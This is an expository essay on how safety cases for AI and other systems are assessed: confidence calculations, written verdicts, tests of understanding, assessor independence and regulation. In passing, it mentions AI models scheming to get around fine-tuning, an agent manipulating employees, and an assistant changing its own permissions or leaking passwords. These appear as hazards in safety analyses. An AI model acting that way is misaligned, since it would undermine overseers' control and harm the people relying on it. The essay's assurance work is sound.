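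Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the 12 methods assess an argument's soundness and strength in one calculation. In Assurance 2.0, assessors check soundness first. They could not accept a side-claim with 0.01% confidence, so they would never begin the calculation. This answers the extreme examples but not the moderate ones. Suppose an assessor accepts 20 equally important subclaims, 19 with 95% confidence and one with 60%. The average is 93%, so a chief executive who saw only that figure would not know that one subclaim was weak.

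### The method of December 2025

Bloomfield and Rushby's new method starts with all the ways in which a claim could be false, which they call concerns. Some concerns are more likely than others and so count for more. Confidence in the claim is the share of these concerns that the subclaims eliminate, and the way to calculate it depends on why there are several subclaims:

| Why there are several subclaims | How to combine them | Example | Result |
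|---|---|---|---|
| They cover separate parts of the risk. | Average them, weighted by share of the risk. | 90% confidence for 60% of the risk, 95% for 30%, 80% for 10% | 90.5% |
| They check the same thing in independent ways. | Multiply the doubts. | 95% from testing, 90% from static analysis, in which software examines code without running it | 99.5% |
| One eliminates every concern that the other does. | Take the higher. | 95% and 90% | 95% |
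| Each stage depends on the one before. | Multiply the confidences. | 48%, 81% and 56% | 21.8% |

The assessor then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. In the top row, the side-claim is that the subclaims cover all the risk without overlapping. If the assessor is 99% confident in it, the final result is 89.6%.

Suppose the top row describes the coding assistant, with destroyed data making up 60% of the risk, security flaws 30% and everything else 10%. If the company deleted the subclaim about everything else, nothing would cover that 10%, and the result would fall from 90.5% to 82.5%. That drop is a clear improvement on the old rules. But if the company also rescaled the other two shares to total 100%, the result would rise to 91.7%. Only the side-claim prevents this, so the calculation still depends on someone checking that the list of hazards is complete.

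The weighted average is also easy to misread. If C requires all three subclaims, and one has only an 80% chance of being true, the chance that C is true cannot be more than 80%. The 90.5% makes more sense as the share of concerns the case has dealt with. This share can help the company decide where to do more work, but a chief executive would probably take it to mean the chance that the assistant is safe.

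The second row of the table raises a different problem. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident in the side-claim that testing and static analysis are independent enough. Multiplying 99.5% by 90% gives about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this that a second method adds little when the side-claim is weak. But testing would still provide 95% confidence if the two methods were not independent, so adding static analysis should not reduce the result. If the assessor gives 90% weight to the 99.5% that applies when the side-claim is true, and 10% weight to the 95% that applies when it is false, the result is about 99%.

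When subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a Bayesian network by hand. In their example, faulty software has a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the test oracle that judges the results is unreliable. If engineers first require a specification that is easy to test, the chance falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they made up the input numbers and value such models mainly for showing which changes would matter most.

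### A number for a frontier AI case

Barrett and colleagues tried the original two rules on part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer could take its model offline within seven days if someone used it for a new type of attack. Staff would have to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five more, and shut the model down within one more day.

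This small fragment has seven elements that need a probability. To be 95% confident in the claim, an assessor would have to be about 99.3% confident in each of them. With illustrative probabilities of between 60% and 90%, confidence in the claim was about 17% under the product rule and zero under the sum of doubts.

The new method does not help much here. The last row of the table shows the confidence in each of the three stages. Each stage depends on the one before, so it is correct to multiply these figures. The result is low because the plan fails if any stage fails, which is a real weakness.

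Barrett and colleagues also asked 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini to play experts and estimate how likely defeaters were to be true. They first tested the approach on 100 forecasting questions, where its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. In the cyberattack case, the estimates for seven of eight defeaters were between 62% and 73%. The eighth defeater, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, was estimated at 19%. Repeating the process gave similar estimates, but this does not show that they are accurate, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

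For deciding which defeaters to investigate first, they propose this order:

1. Defeaters that challenge the logic of the argument.
2. Defeaters that would require the largest changes to the case or the system if sustained, since those changes could make other work useless.
3. All the others, from the highest score to the lowest.

With equal weights, the score is (probability + impact) / effort. Probability is the chance that the defeater is true, impact is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the top claim, and effort is a rating from 0 to 1. One defeater is that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, which scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. Another is that executives might ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure, which scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The team should therefore investigate the undetected attacks first.

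The order of the three steps is sensible, but the score has a serious flaw because it leaves out how much harm would follow if the defeater were true. A 5% chance that the assistant leaks passwords would usually score far below a 75% chance that the trial logs contain a small gap. The impact numbers in the example are also so small that they hardly affect the result. Barrett and colleagues let teams choose their own weights and advise them to check how much the weights change the ranking, but changing the weights cannot add harm to the formula.

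Practitioners seem unconvinced by quantitative methods. Of the 19 whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 viewed them negatively and only one viewed them positively. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the old rules help to compare arguments but don't produce a figure that anyone should trust on its own.

### Can anyone meet the standard for AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby write that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the developer has dealt with them. Nobody understands a frontier AI model that well. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it may be infeasible to find reasons to trust an AI system after it is built, because it lacks the structure and design that could provide them. The objection is that no assessor could honestly reach an indefeasible judgement that such a system is safe.

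Barrett and colleagues found a specific version of this problem. A developer cannot test a model for types of cyberattack that nobody has invented, so it promises to watch for them after deployment. That leaves a residual doubt about whether the monitoring would detect a completely new type of attack. Assurance 2.0 requires people to assess the risk from that doubt, but they cannot do this convincingly without knowing what the attack would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest a fourth type of residual doubt, "contextual doubt", for things outside the developer's control. This might remind people to list such doubts, but they would still not know how large the risks are.

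One reply is that assessors need to understand only the parts on which safety depends, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards. If the coding assistant's account cannot delete live data, H1 depends on the permission system, which engineers understand well. The assessor would still have to check that the assistant cannot change its own permissions or get someone else to delete the data. Guards are less useful for H2 because no simple program can recognise every exploitable flaw in the code the assistant writes.

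Developers can also make a smaller claim. Flight tests might include about 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make hundreds of millions. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying, and that safe operation then supports confidence in the next period. The company could start by letting ten programmers use the assistant for a month, but this experience would count for less if the supplier replaced the underlying model. Gradual deployment also offers little protection against a harm so severe that it must not happen even once.

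Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which means showing that people could recover even from harms nobody foresaw. Good backups can restore a database whatever destroyed it, but some harms can't be undone, such as a leak of customer records.

For some systems, none of these replies will be enough, and the assessor should then conclude that the case does not justify deployment. That judgement can be indefeasible, because an assessor can be confident that a serious doubt remains without knowing whether it is true. People may then have to do without a system that would have been safe. If the chief executive overrules the assessor, the doubt should stay marked as significant, since it does not become residual just because nobody knows how to resolve it.

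## What must the written judgement say?

Bloomfield and Rushby want every assessment of a safety case to end with a sentencing statement, in which the assessor gives a verdict and explains why it is sound. They object to assessors who simply inspect a case and "sign off", because a signature doesn't show what the assessor read, understood or doubted. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, endorsed the safety case without reading the reports behind it, and the endorsement would have looked much the same if QinetiQ had read them.

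Many people who rely on the statement will never read the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that the executives who decide on deployment may have little technical background, and recommends showing them confidence visually where possible. A coloured diagram could show a chief executive which part of the argument is weak, but she would still need a sentence or two explaining why and what would fix it.

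### Three verdicts

Bloomfield and Rushby's template offers three verdicts: the system is adequately safe, it is unsafe, or the case is insufficient to make a judgement. These correspond to the three possible values of C, the top claim about the coding assistant: true, false and unsupported. To write "unsafe", the assessor needs evidence of danger, such as a test in which the assistant leaked a password. A serious unresolved doubt is enough for "insufficient".

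Neither "unsafe" nor "insufficient" supports deployment, but an assessor who writes "insufficient" because it sounds politer could leave the company improving its paperwork when it should be redesigning the assistant. A hurried executive might also read "insufficient" as "no problem found". The assessor can prevent both mistakes by stating the doubt and what would settle it.

The template has no verdict of "safe, with conditions". An assessor who would accept the assistant for only ten programmers can ask the developer to narrow the top claim to that number, then judge the narrower claim. The template also does not provide for an assessor who accepts the conclusion but rejects the argument, as has happened in some published reviews.

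### Seven reasons for the verdict

After the verdict, the assessor gives seven reasons to believe the verdict is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby supply only the headings, so assessors have to work out what a good entry contains. One quick check is to replace the system's name with another system's and see whether the entry is still true, in which case it contains nothing specific to the system being assessed.

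**Context and criticality.** The assessor identifies the decision, who could be harmed and how badly. Writing only "I have considered the importance of this decision" is not enough. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. A month's trial with ten programmers is therefore less critical than a full launch of the same assistant.

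In the **system** entry, the assessor explains how the system works, what its main hazards are and which parts of the design control them. For the coding assistant, the entry might explain that a separate program runs its commands under an account that cannot delete live data, so H1 depends on the account and not on the model's good behaviour. A paragraph copied from the developer's description may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the assessor understands the system.

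An assessor who has followed the argument can trace a path from a piece of evidence to the top claim and identify the step most likely to fail. Writing that "the argument is clear and well structured" doesn't show this, because the same words could describe a case for almost any claim, including a false one.

**Sufficiency of evidence.** A useful entry estimates what each important piece of evidence could have revealed. If the security engineers notice every flaw they see, their review of 300 code changes has a 95% chance of exposing a type of flaw that occurs in one change in 100, but only a 3% chance if it occurs in one change in 10,000. "The developer provided extensive evidence" describes only the amount. A confidence score can't replace this entry either. In slides for NCC Group (2024), which owns Adelard, Bloomfield explains that such numbers are meant for exploring trade-offs, not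 for delivering a verdict.

**Doubts explored.** The assessor lists the serious defeaters, how each was resolved, and who accepted any that remain. The list should distinguish the assessor's own doubts from those the developer had already recorded. If they all came from the developer, the assessor may not have looked for others. A reader who is told only that "no significant issues remain" can't tell whether the assessor looked.

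The written judgement must name evidence that would make the assessor withdraw it, such as a working password in the assistant's outgoing messages. Naming the evidence before launch makes it harder to explain away afterwards. The evidence must be specific, because "new evidence could change this judgement" is true of every judgement.

An assessor can state exactly what would change the verdict and still meet the requirement that the judgement be indefeasible, provided they have looked for it and are confident that it won't turn up. An assessor who can't think of anything that would change their mind probably doesn't know what the verdict depends on.

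**Biases and fallacies.** The assessor describes what might have pushed them towards one verdict and what they did about it. For example, they may have read the developer's list of hazards before making their own, or known that the launch date was a week away. They should report steps that a reader can check, such as asking a colleague to argue that the assistant is unsafe. A statement that they remained objective is worth little, because people seldom notice their own biases.

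None of the seven headings covers the assessor's own competence or independence, which a reader would also need to know about.

### A case about the case

Bloomfield and Rushby call an account of this kind a "metacase", meaning a case about the case. Its main claim is that the assessor reached a sound verdict on the safety case's argument that the assistant is acceptably safe. The seven reasons can serve as subclaims.

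People can also raise defeaters against a metacase. For example, if the assessor read only a summary of the trial logs, there is much less reason to rely on the assessor, even though the assistant is no more dangerous.

One safety case may need several metacases. An auditor may want to know whether the developer followed the regulations, while a technical evaluator wants to know how the system works. Patrick Graydon of NASA argues that people with different purposes may misunderstand a case written for only one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby are less pessimistic, but they want software to produce separate summaries for different reviewers.

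### Is the top claim the right claim?

The assessor must also explain how the top claim relates to the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions a system must meet before deployment. A developer can prove the top claim without showing that the system meets these criteria.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of RobotCorp, a company that makes robots for shared workplaces and wants to write their software with a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp hopes to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case for that model. But it requires any losses to stay below $10 million, while "severe harm" in DeepMind's case was assumed to mean more than $1 billion. Even a flawless version of DeepMind's case would not rule out a loss of $500 million. The case also relies on oversight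 inside Google, which RobotCorp would not receive with the model.

For the coding assistant, suppose the company will accept at most a 1% chance per year of losing live customer data. The programmers give the assistant about 1.25 million tasks a year, so the chance of it destroying data must be no more than about 1 in 125 million per task. A trial of 5,000 tasks with no data loss is far too small to show this, so H1 needs other support, such as the account's permissions.

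Bloomfield and Rushby expect a safety case to deliver judgements of both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. The acceptance criteria should therefore cover both. Assessors should not set the criteria themselves, because how much risk to tolerate is a social and political question about who bears the risk and who benefits. Bloomfield and Rushby report one judgement that the tolerable risk of being killed by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times lower than the tolerable risk of being killed in an accident caused by a human driver. If the company has set no limit on risk, the assessor should say so in the verdict.

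The verdict also applies only to the system the assessor examined. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim identify the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the tools and the operating conditions. It also recommends that developers list the changes that would require a new assessment. RobotCorp's claim lasts three months. If the company changes the model, the software around it or its permissions, the agent is not allowed to merge code until the new version has passed the checks.

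### An invented example

Suppose the company has added the permission settings of the assistant's account to its evidence, but nobody has yet investigated the leaked passwords. The assessor might write the following statement, which is invented:

> **Decision.** I assessed whether version 4 of the coding assistant is acceptably safe for our 200 programmers to use on our code and live systems. The board accepts at most a 1% chance per year of losing live customer data, and the same chance of exposing it. We could restore a deleted database within a day but could not take back leaked records. **System.** The assistant reads files, proposes commands and looks up error messages through an outside service. A separate program runs the commands under an account that cannot delete live data. **Reasoning.** H1 follows from the limits on that account. C also needs W, the claim that the case covers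 every hazard, and I cannot accept W. **Evidence.** The permission settings strongly support H1. The review of 300 code changes could easily have missed a rare flaw, so H2 needs more support. **Doubts.** A network engineer found that the assistant can copy passwords into messages to the outside service. Nobody has tested how often this happens. **What would change my mind.** If the assistant sends out even one fake password in a test, I will judge this version unsafe. If the company blocks the outside service and shows that the block works, I will withdraw this doubt. **Bias.** I read the developer's list of hazards before making my own, and I missed the leak. The network engineer had not seen the list. **Verdict.** The case is insufficient to judge.

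The company now knows it must investigate the leak and find better evidence for H2. A reader can check most of the entries by looking up the permission settings or talking to the network engineer. But a language model could have written the whole statement from the safety case and the record of defeaters, and the assessor could have signed it after a quick read.

### Does the signer understand the case?

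People often believe they understand how something works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that reviewers may think they understand a system because the document they are reading is familiar or fluent. He also borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on AI-assisted programming, where people can produce working software faster than they learn how it works, and then struggle to correct it.

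A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise, but AI weakens that inference. In slides titled *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Bloomfield distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from people who produce them despite struggling. AI could help a great deal if the struggle is only an obstacle, but handing it the writing removes the benefit if the struggle is what makes a case good.

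Bloomfield also lists ways automation could harm a review. A generated argument may contain plausible errors that are hard to notice. Reviewers who receive a polished case may skip the discussions in which people discover unexpected problems. A case can also be consistent but no longer match how people operate the system.

### Two more documents

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed two documents to deal with this problem. Their proposal draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that people who understand a topic can use what they know.

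The Understanding Basis argues that the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. Experts start with an Assurance 2.0 case and examine four things:

- Internal coherence: whether the argument holds together, and whether it does so only because someone left out awkward facts.
- Tethering: whether evidence connects the argument to the real system.
- "Felicitous falsehoods": simplifications that are not literally true but are close enough to help people understand. For example, treating every task as equally likely to leak a password makes the yearly risk easier to grasp.
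- External coherence: whether the case fits with what other fields and sources have found, and explains any differences.

The decision-maker writes the Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. Barrett and colleagues have the decision-maker write the sentencing statement too, but an assessor could use the same method.

The decision-maker has to understand four things: the safety justification (the claims, argument and evidence), the system in its context, the decision itself (including what happens if it is wrong), and why the company is facing this decision rather than another. RobotCorp, for instance, could speed up its programming by training its engineers or buying better conventional tools. A chief executive who understood the coding agent perfectly but never considered these options could still be answering the wrong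 question.

For each object, the decision-maker has to demonstrate five capabilities. These are some of the tests that the team devised for RobotCorp's system:

| Capability | Test | How to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, work out how the agent's abilities could lead to each type of harm. | Match the routes in the case, record any omissions and defend any additions. |
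| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes, then answer questions for 15 minutes. | The colleague can correctly restate the hazards and controls. |
| Predict | Say how the risks would shift after changes that an expert has kept secret, such as halving the number of human overseers. | At least five of six predictions are correct or well reasoned. |
| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. | Find and explain all of them. |
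| Revise | Name the evidence that would change the recommendation in either direction. | Each condition is concrete, measurable and relevant to an important claim. |

Nobody can understand every part of a large case, so the decision-maker may defer to others but has to record where they do so and justify it. The chief executive could rely on a network engineer to judge whether the block on the outside service works, as long as she knows that C depends on that block. But in a large company, she may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a research head, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how she could show that the whole chain deserves her trust.

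A register records what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. One team member admitted to knowing only the role of Gemini's internal architecture, but judged that only the model's results mattered to the decision. Another did not understand at all where RobotCorp's target of a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm came from, and the decision did depend on that. A gap the decision depends on counts as a defeater of the decision-maker's claim to understand enough, so the decision-maker has to close it, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

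The statement can also include unease. One team member became wary because the argument for RobotCorp's controls seemed so complete. Under the method, assessors who feel this way should look for something missing, and the unease becomes a defeater if the search does not resolve it.

### What the trial showed

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the RobotCorp example for 12 weeks, with help from a team leader and Bloomfield. They played the roles of experts and decision-makers, and each wrote about one of the four objects.

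The team first asked whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent, but found serious doubts that it could not resolve. It then limited the agent to product development, added controls, and changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should keep investing in those controls and in evidence that they work. Comparing the case with official British guidance on insider threats also revealed possible routes to harm that the case had missed, such as the agent manipulating employees or helping a malicious one gain new skills.

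Barrett and colleagues report that writing the personal statements forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case themselves. This is encouraging, but the team members were also helping to develop the method. Nobody else worked on the same case without it, so an ordinary review might have found the same gaps.

The team wrote 33 tests across the four objects, but nobody took any of them. The trial therefore shows that people can write such tests, but it provides no evidence that the tests distinguish people who understand a case from people who don't. The team also had no evidence yet that the new controls worked, and the case was too immature for them to analyse residual doubts.

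### Will it all become boilerplate?

Experience with compliance forms suggests that people will soon copy last year's statement and change only the date. The seven headings are easy to fill with stock phrases, and a language model can easily add specific details to them. Bloomfield himself worries that automation could produce "persuasive paperwork" in large quantities.

The trial already contains hints of this. The form lists three ways to deal with a serious gap, but in one register the team member entered all three beside each of the three gaps instead of choosing one. The register for the choice of decision reads "None identified", although its author worried in the next entry that the available tests might never be good enough to settle whether an AI tool is safe. These were early drafts about an imaginary company, by people who wanted the method to work. An executive with a launch date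 has less time to fill in the register and more reason to leave it blank.

Even so, a specific statement is harder to sign carelessly than a general one. If QinetiQ had been required to name the reports it had read and the doubts it had explored, it would have had to read the reports, admit that it hadn't, or lie. Even a lie would have been better than a bare endorsement, because a lie about particular reports is easy to expose. But people who regard the exercise as a formality may sign anyway, and no study has yet compared detailed statements with simple signatures.

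The tests offer better protection than the written entries. Nobody can change a recorded prediction after seeing the result, and eloquence won't help someone who has missed a planted error. The tests also take time, and few executives would do 33 of them. For the coding assistant, one planted error and a few predictions might take an afternoon, which seems reasonable before giving an AI access to live systems. A decision that could lead to deaths would justify many more tests. In the trial, the team left decision-makers to mark several of their own tests, which defeats the purpose. Someone else has to plant the errors, keep the changes secret and mark the answers.

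## Who should assess, and how independent must they be?

A sentencing statement is unreliable if its writer lacks the knowledge to find faults or has a reason to overlook them. In *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?*, the Independent Safety Assurance Working Group (2011) asks the assessor to judge, independently of everyone who designs, builds or operates the system, whether the safety requirements are adequate for the planned use and whether the system meets them. An assessor who checks only whether the system meets its requirements could approve a coding assistant that never deletes live data, as required, but leaks passwords, which the requirements don't cover.

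### What each kind of assessor can find

An auditor checks whether the developer followed the required process. For the coding assistant, an auditor would confirm that staff carried out a hazard analysis, that the right people signed the record, and that it covers the current version. The analysis could pass all three checks even though the staff missed the leaked passwords.

A technical evaluator studies how the system works and how the argument fits together. They would see that the top claim, C, depends on W, the claim that the case covers all the hazards, and would want to know what the assistant can access. A domain specialist, such as the network engineer who found the leak, knows one part of the system in depth but may not know which claims depend on it. A regulator can compare cases from several companies and consider the people outside those companies who would bear the risk, but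 usually has less time for any one system.

Assurance 2.0 makes specialists especially important. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the details of hazard analyses, test methods and mathematical proofs outside the main argument, so that experts can examine them using the methods of their own fields. The argument for W would include only the claim that a competent team used an accepted method and produced a list of hazards. Someone who understands hazard analysis still has to check the record for gaps.

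The car industry formally separates checking how a team worked from judging whether its safety measures are adequate. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* explains that under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, reviews of key documents and audits of the process establish whether the team worked in the required way. A "functional safety assessment" then uses those results to judge whether the safety measures are suitable and effective. *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electronics industry association ZVEI, treats full compliance with ISO 26262 as necessary but not generally sufficient for a safe product, so the assessment is still needed when an audit finds no problems.

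Patrick Graydon warns that a case written for one kind of reader may mislead another, and this applies to W. The statement "Experienced staff used a well-accepted method" fully answers an auditor's question, but a technical evaluator might then take the auditor's approval to mean that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the strict, uniform structure of Assurance 2.0 makes an argument easy for every kind of reader to interpret and challenge.

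Their reply deals with readers who misunderstand the argument, but it is less help with readers who understand it and each assume that someone else has checked the hazard record. Each reviewer can guard against this by listing the parts they examined, so that the team can see which parts nobody checked.

Assessors also need to talk to the people who worked on the system. *Safety Case Development*, which draws on a study of industrial safety cases, reports that projects usually have a few key individuals whose knowledge of the system's safety is never included in the safety case. For example, the engineer who set up the coding assistant's account may remember a temporary exception to its permissions that nobody wrote down.

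### Person, department or organisation

Engineering standards usually require more independence when a failure would be worse. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4 to express how dependably a safety function must work. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapted the scheme for American mines, using three levels defined by the harm a failure could cause. The table compares its recommendations with those in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, as reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*.

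| Level | Expected harm to people, in the mining guide | Assessor under IEC 61508 | Assessor in the mining guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Injury that needs non-emergency treatment | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Serious injury that needs emergency treatment | Independent person, preferably a department | Independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | Life-threatening injury | Independent department, preferably an organisation | Independent department or third party |
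| SIL 4 | Level not used | Independent organisation | Level not used |

Sammarco and Fries list reasons besides the severity of possible harm to choose a more independent assessor, including a complex or novel design, new technology, and a lack of service history or experience with similar designs. Nearly all of these apply to the coding assistant. Even if the company thought the possible harm was modest, it would have good reason to choose an assessor from another department over a colleague of the people who built the assistant.

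ISO 26262 has a similar scale, which it applies according to a car's own version of the SIL:

- **I0:** someone other than the author should carry out the check, but the check itself is only advisable.
- **I1:** a different person must do it.
- **I2:** that person must come from another team and report to a different direct superior.
- **I3:** that person must come from a department or organisation that is independent in its management, its resources and its authority to release the product.

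The step from I1 to I2 matters because two engineers with the same manager may both suffer if the product is late. At I3, the people who want to release the product also have no control over the assessor's budget.

Railway signalling has several layers of checking. Under the 2018 edition of EN 50129, which NEN (2018) distributes in the Netherlands, a designer may not verify or validate their own system. The verifier checks the output of each phase of the work, and the validator judges whether the finished system is fit for its intended use. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the validator may not report to the project manager. The independent safety assessor must be outside the project team and may not report to its manager at any level, but can work for the supplier. (CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) is a newer edition.)

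UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also allows the assessor to be an employee. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial 2021 guide by a main contributor to the standard, explains that the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team make the substantive technical assessment. The people with the most to lose from a bad verdict therefore make the hardest judgement. UL revised the requirements on external and independent assessment in 2022.

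So "independent" seldom means "external". According to the automation firm Omron, even the "independent organisation" that IEC 61508 requires at SIL 4 can belong to the same company if it has separate management and resources and the necessary skills. But a small company may have to hire outsiders to get even an independent person. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) also lets an internal or external body assess significant changes to a railway, if that body is separate from the people who did the design and the risk assessment.

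There are good reasons to let insiders assess a safety case. They can read confidential material, they know whom to ask, and they can follow a project for years. But they may share the project team's assumptions about what could go wrong, and changing who they report to does not remove that risk.

### Independence does not guarantee a thorough review

The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group notes that IEC 61508 makes strong recommendations about how independent the assessor should be but gives little guidance on how thorough the assessment should be. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* describes a typical assessment in which one or two people prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on site. They spot-check the main documents and interview staff, often using a checklist.

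That may be enough for a familiar type of shutdown valve, for which engineers have decades of experience and a list of known faults, but it would be a poor way to find a new hazard in an AI system. Hiring outsiders doesn't ensure a careful review either, as QinetiQ's work on the Nimrod showed.

The Working Group recommends basing the depth of a review on the severity of the hazard. If a test is critical, the assessor may need to watch it and examine its aims, its specification and the environment it runs in. For the coding assistant, an assessor could watch the test that uses fake passwords and choose where to plant them.

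An assessor can also lose independence during the review. Suppose the assessor tells the developer to install a certain filter for outgoing passwords. If the filter later turns out to be weak, the assessor has to criticise their own advice. The Working Group therefore recommends that assessors point out weaknesses and missing evidence, and that the developer ask a separate consultant how to fix them. It also advises assessors to document any advice they give. A strict ban on advice would have a drawback, since the developer may spend weeks looking for an easy solution that the assessor has already seen.

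### Delegated assessment and the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had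 told the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents reported perceiving potential undue pressure. The employees had technical knowledge and access, but their careers depended on Boeing.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from the FAA, NASA and aviation authorities in other countries, concluded that delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. The team also found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function, so the FAA's specialists had only fragmented information about it.

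A regulator can rely on a company's own employees if they are free to report bad news, or if the regulator knows enough to discover it without them. Both safeguards failed for MCAS. One aircraft can't show that delegation generally fails, though, and most airliners certified under this system have been very safe.

### Who pays, what they see and whether the verdict binds

AI companies usually choose who reviews their models and what those reviewers may see, and they often pay for the review. The Working Group advises the assessor and the customer to agree on the depth of an assessment. This is reasonable when the customer is buying a product and wants to know whether it is safe. But when the customer is the developer, the company whose work is under review helps decide how hard the assessor looks for faults.

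The incentives are better in the coding-assistant example than at a frontier AI company, because the company that hired the assessor suffers if the assistant deletes live data. If a frontier model helps someone carry out a deadly attack, most of the victims will have had no say in choosing the assessor. To reduce the conflict of interest, the board could appoint the assessor and fix the fee before the review starts, or a regulator could choose the assessor and bill the developer.

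Who pays the assessor matters less if the assessor cannot see the evidence. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some things, such as instructions for building a weapon or details that would help a competitor. But an assessor who has seen only a summary of a test should treat the claims that depend on that test as unsupported, or state that the verdict assumes the summary is accurate. Readers of the verdict may also be unable to see the evidence behind it. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments using material that the public could not see.

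According to the 2021 guide, a UL 4600 assessment report states how far the developer met the standard's requirements but does not disclose the contents of the safety case. This protects trade secrets, but readers cannot tell whether the assessor missed something. A frontier AI company could at least publish a list of what it withheld and which conclusions depend on each item.

Assessments also differ in what happens afterwards. In process industries such as chemicals, the operator must have an assessment done before start-up. Sammarco and Fries give the assessor three possible results: acceptance, qualified acceptance and rejection. The last two come with a list of problems that the supplier is responsible for resolving.

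Outside reviewers of frontier AI have much less power, and at Anthropic they have no vote on deployment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

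These scores measure written promises, so a company may do more than its framework requires. They are also a year old, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy. Still, Stelling and colleagues found that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance alone it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Much of what a typical framework lacks is therefore already in at least one competitor's framework.

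Giving the assessor a veto would stop a chief executive from ignoring a serious doubt, but it would also increase the pressure on the assessor and give them a decision that involves more than safety. A weaker rule would let the company deploy a system against the assessor's verdict only after publishing a reply to each unresolved doubt.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers can require a developer to have a safety framework, to follow it, or to show that a particular model is safe enough. These duties are easy to confuse, but a company whose framework requires only a trial of 5,000 tasks could follow it perfectly and still release an assistant that leaks passwords.

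The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a safety case. Companies sign it voluntarily to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, developers must also report on each model, justifying why its risks are acceptable and describing the conditions that would invalidate that justification. The description of these conditions resembles the entry in a sentencing statement about what would change the assessor's mind.

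Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, but they do not have to judge whether the developer's whole justification succeeds. The AI Office can question the justification, but the Code does not require the office's approval before deployment.

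California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they can meet this requirement by truthfully reporting little involvement.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a single fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue. These fines also give companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development.

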